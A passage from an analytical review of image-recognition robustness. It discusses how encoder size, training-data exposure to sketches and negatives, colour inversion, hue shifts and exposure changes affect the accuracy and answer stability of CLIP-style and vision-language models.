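ERM with a ResNet-50 averages about 85.5 per cent, so a better encoder raises accuracy far more than the specialised training methods did.

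In percentage points, the description helps the largest encoder of each family least, although DINOv3's gain peaks at the middle size. The paper explains the trend with a small example. In one domain, x lies between 0 and 2 and the classes divide at 1, and in another, x lies between 4 and 6 and they divide at 5. A classifier with a single threshold needs to be told the domain, but a more flexible one can infer it from x. On this account, a larger encoder is flexible enough to make the description redundant.

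The gain shrinks partly because better encoders leave fewer errors to correct. DINOv3's gain falls from 1.6 points with the small encoder to 0.8 with the large one, but the share of errors removed hardly changes. CLIP's gain, however, vanishes by both measures.

With the DINOv3 base encoder, a linear classifier trained only on paintings, cartoons and sketches reached 79.6 per cent accuracy on photographs, even though photographs were presumably the most common kind of picture in the encoder's training data. Adding the domain description raised accuracy to 90.8 per cent. The term v_k · m is the same for every picture in a domain, so the description can only raise or lower each class's score by a fixed amount. The features must therefore have separated the classes fairly well already, and much of the error came from the linear classifier.

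The same fixed adjustment could not correct a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels of negatives, because inversion reverses the classifier's scores and the description only adds a constant to each class's score. Whether a classifier on frozen features works on negatives depends on whether the encoder already gives a picture and its negative similar features. PACS does not test this.

### Generalisation or exposure

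Sketches are a new kind of image for a network trained only on photographs. It is much less clear that they are new to CLIP, because it was trained on images from the web, where sketches and cartoons are common.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish two kinds of overlap between training and test data. A training set can contain near-copies of the test pictures or different pictures in the same style. A 2023 study had removed near-copies of pictures in six test sets from LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions, and found that CLIP still generalised well, but the study had not removed whole styles.

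To find out how much of each style remained, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand. They used most of these pictures to train classifiers that separate natural pictures from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. The strict count below includes only pictures classified with high confidence, so it is a lower bound.

| Training set | Pictures | Renditions, strict count | Renditions, looser estimate |
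|---|---|---|---|
| LAION without duplicates | 200 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| The same without near-copies of test pictures | 187 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |

So removing near-copies had left at least 12 million renditions in the training set. When the team trained CLIP on 57 million natural pictures alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalising to new styles. This is good evidence that exposure explains a significant part of CLIP's success with styles. It doesn't explain all of it, because the team's experiments with mixed training sets also found some generalisation from one kind of picture to the other.

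The result does not carry over directly to colour, because the images were sorted by texture. A picture with its fine texture intact counted as natural, and a photographic negative keeps all its texture. The 57 million natural pictures may therefore include negatives and recoloured photographs, and there seems to be no published count of either in LAION.

Even a tiny share of negatives could matter. If one picture in 20,000 were a negative, 200 million pictures would include 10,000, the same as the number of negative letters from which Hosseini and colleagues' small CNN learned to read negative digits. Recognising thousands of kinds of object is much harder than reading ten digits, so this comparison only shows that exposure is plausible. The direct test would be to sort LAION by polarity instead of texture, then train one CLIP model with the negatives and one without.

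CLIP is still sensitive to colour despite its large-scale pre-training, because FOCAL improved its accuracy under colour shifts by correcting the images first.

### Questions about inverted pictures

*VLM-RobustBench*, from March 2026, tests vision-language models directly on inversion. It covers 11 models with downloadable weights, from 4 to 30 billion parameters: five from the Qwen3-VL family, three from InternVL3.5, two from Molmo2 and one from Gemma 3. It uses 49 image changes, of which 42 come in three strengths and seven, including inversion, are either on or off, making 133 settings in total.

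The models answered multiple-choice questions from two sets. The 869 questions from MMBench are mostly about what a picture shows. The 532 from MMMU-Pro are specialist questions in 30 subjects, with ten options each. The main results are averages over the nine models that had to reply with a single letter; the other two reason at length before answering. On unaltered pictures, the nine averaged about 88 per cent on MMBench and 36 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

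The models also answered every question with the picture removed. Having the picture raised scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The table gives the points lost under each on-or-off change, and that loss as a share of the gain from having the picture.

| Change | MMBench, points lost | Share of picture's worth | MMMU-Pro, points lost | Share of picture's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
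| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | 22% | 4.2 | 35% |
| Inversion | 10.1 | 22% | 1.4 | 12% |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 | 15% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Histogram equalisation | 3.5 | 7% | 0.3 | 3% |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 7% | 0.4 | 3% |
| Channel swap | 3.2 | 7% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | 0% | −0.2 | −2% |

The models still answered about 78 per cent of MMBench questions correctly from colour-inverted pictures, so inversion left most of the information they needed. The small networks of 2017 lost far more accuracy, but on a different task.

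Solarising inverts only the pixels above a threshold. On a scale of 0 to 255, a threshold of 200 lowered MMBench scores by 5.6 points, and a threshold of 64 lowered them by about 10. Solarising loses information because an inverted bright pixel can end up with the same value as a pixel that was already dark. Full inversion lowered scores by about as much, even though it preserves all the information in the image.

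The paper gives no figure for hue shifts on MMBench, but they are absent from its lists of the five most harmful changes for each model at each strength. The average loss is therefore at most about 1.7 points for a shift of 10°, 5.4 for 40° and 9.5 for 90°, and may be much smaller. A cyclic channel swap is exactly a hue shift of 120°, while swapping two channels mirrors the colour wheel, so the 3.2-point loss for channel swap is probably a better guide to the loss from a large hue shift. On MMMU-Pro, a 10° shift raised accuracy by less than half a point, which is probably noise.

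The brightness change closest to a value shift multiplies every channel by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. Factors of 0.7 and 0.3 made almost no difference on MMBench. A factor of 0.1 leaves a nearly black picture, and the paper reports an average loss of 1.6 points over the nine models but 4.0 for the three Qwen models among them. These figures are hard to reconcile, because other model families had at least as many answers turn from right to wrong. By either figure, the models lost fewer points from this darkening than from inversion.

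Larger models were not reliably more robust. With ten times the parameters, the average loss on MMBench across all 133 settings was 0.4 points smaller for Qwen3-VL and 1.4 points smaller for InternVL3.5. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL's loss was about 3 points larger, probably because the larger models relied more on the image. Each trend is based on three models. Reasoning before answering did not help either. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points on MMBench when it answered directly and 3.2 when told to think step by step.

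### Why inversion hurt more on MMBench

*VLM-RobustBench* argues that results on the two question sets differ because perception, unlike reasoning, depends on absolute colour relationships.

A simpler explanation is that MMMU-Pro depends less on the picture. If inversion had removed the same 22 per cent of the accuracy gained from the picture there, accuracy would have fallen by 2.6 points. It fell by 1.4, so this explanation accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.7-point difference between the two sets' losses. The remaining 1.2 points could be chance, since the standard error for one model on 532 questions is about 1.1 points, though it is smaller for an average of nine models.

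The other rows of the table make chance a less likely explanation. Both flips removed a larger share of the picture's worth on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, while inversion, greyscale, channel swap and equalisation all removed a smaller share. Colour therefore seems to matter less on MMMU-Pro, as the paper's explanation predicts. But the same pattern would appear if MMMU-Pro contained more diagrams and charts that remain readable in any colours, so it is weak evidence about reasoning itself.

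Even on MMBench, altered hue cannot be the main reason inversion lowers performance. Greyscale removes hue and a channel swap makes it misleading, yet each lowers performance less than a third as much as inversion does. Of the three, only inversion reverses light and dark across the whole picture, and that reversal is the most likely cause of most of the loss, as it was for greyscale traffic signs.

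Some of the 10.1-point loss may come from the answer key rather than from model errors. If a question asks for the colour of a car and the program inverts the picture, the key still gives the original colour, so a model that correctly names the new one is marked wrong. Questions about hue can explain only a limited part of the loss, because a channel swap also makes the key wrong for most of them and lowers the score by 3.2 points in total. Questions about black, white or brightness are harder to rule out, since inversion changes their correct answers and a channel swap does not.

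The results by category also suggest, but do not establish, that inversion lowers scores partly by changing the right answers. Averaged over all the image changes, MMBench scores fell most on image style and comparison of attributes (5.3 points each). Inverting a photograph can arguably change the right answer in both categories. Recalculating the loss without the questions whose answers inversion changes would show how much of the 10.1 points is due to a failure to recognise things.

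### Answers that change after a mild change of exposure

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, therefore count answer flips, cases where a model answers differently when the picture is altered. In their main comparison, the models reasoned through physics questions whose pictures were up to about 1.6 times brighter or darker than the originals.

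| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Questions with a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

These rates are closer to a worst case, so they cannot be compared directly with the negligible effect of mild darkening in *VLM-RobustBench*. The test used up to 15 random exposures per picture, and a question appears to count if any of them changed the answer. The rate for a single random exposure could therefore be anywhere from a fifteenth of the figure in the table to the full figure, or 0.6 to 9.6 per cent for GPT-5.5.

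Closed models can also give different answers to an identical request, so some of the flips for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may be unrelated to the image. Jung and colleagues removed this randomness for the open models, and when they repeated one complete setting, all 1,040 outputs were identical.

Edits that don't target colour or brightness also flip answers. On separate physics questions, mild exposure changes flipped 42.7 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, wrong white balance flipped 44.3 per cent, and saving the picture twice as a JPEG, which hardly alters its colours, flipped 43.6 per cent. A failure to recognise recoloured objects would not produce such similar rates.

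The more likely cause is the long text that these models write before answering. A model chooses each word by probability, so when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the picture can change which one it chooses. In one example about a robot, two texts were identical until one continued with "a new task" and the other with "another task", and they ended in different actions. At 93 per cent of the points where two texts diverged, the two most probable continuations were less than 0.3 apart in probability, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere.

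Jung and colleagues use this to repair some of the flips without retraining. They collect pairs of original and altered pictures that produce different answers, and record how the model's internal state h changes within each pair. The eight main directions of change form the columns of a matrix U. When the next word is a near-tie, the program replaces h by

h′ = h − α · U Uᵀ h,

which weakens the part of the state that lies along those directions, with α between 0 and 1. For Qwen3-VL-8B under exposure changes, this restored 64.5 per cent of the flipped answers. It also changed 12.6 per cent of the answers to unaltered pictures. The method needs examples of the particular change in advance, and the experiments did not include inversion or hue rotation.
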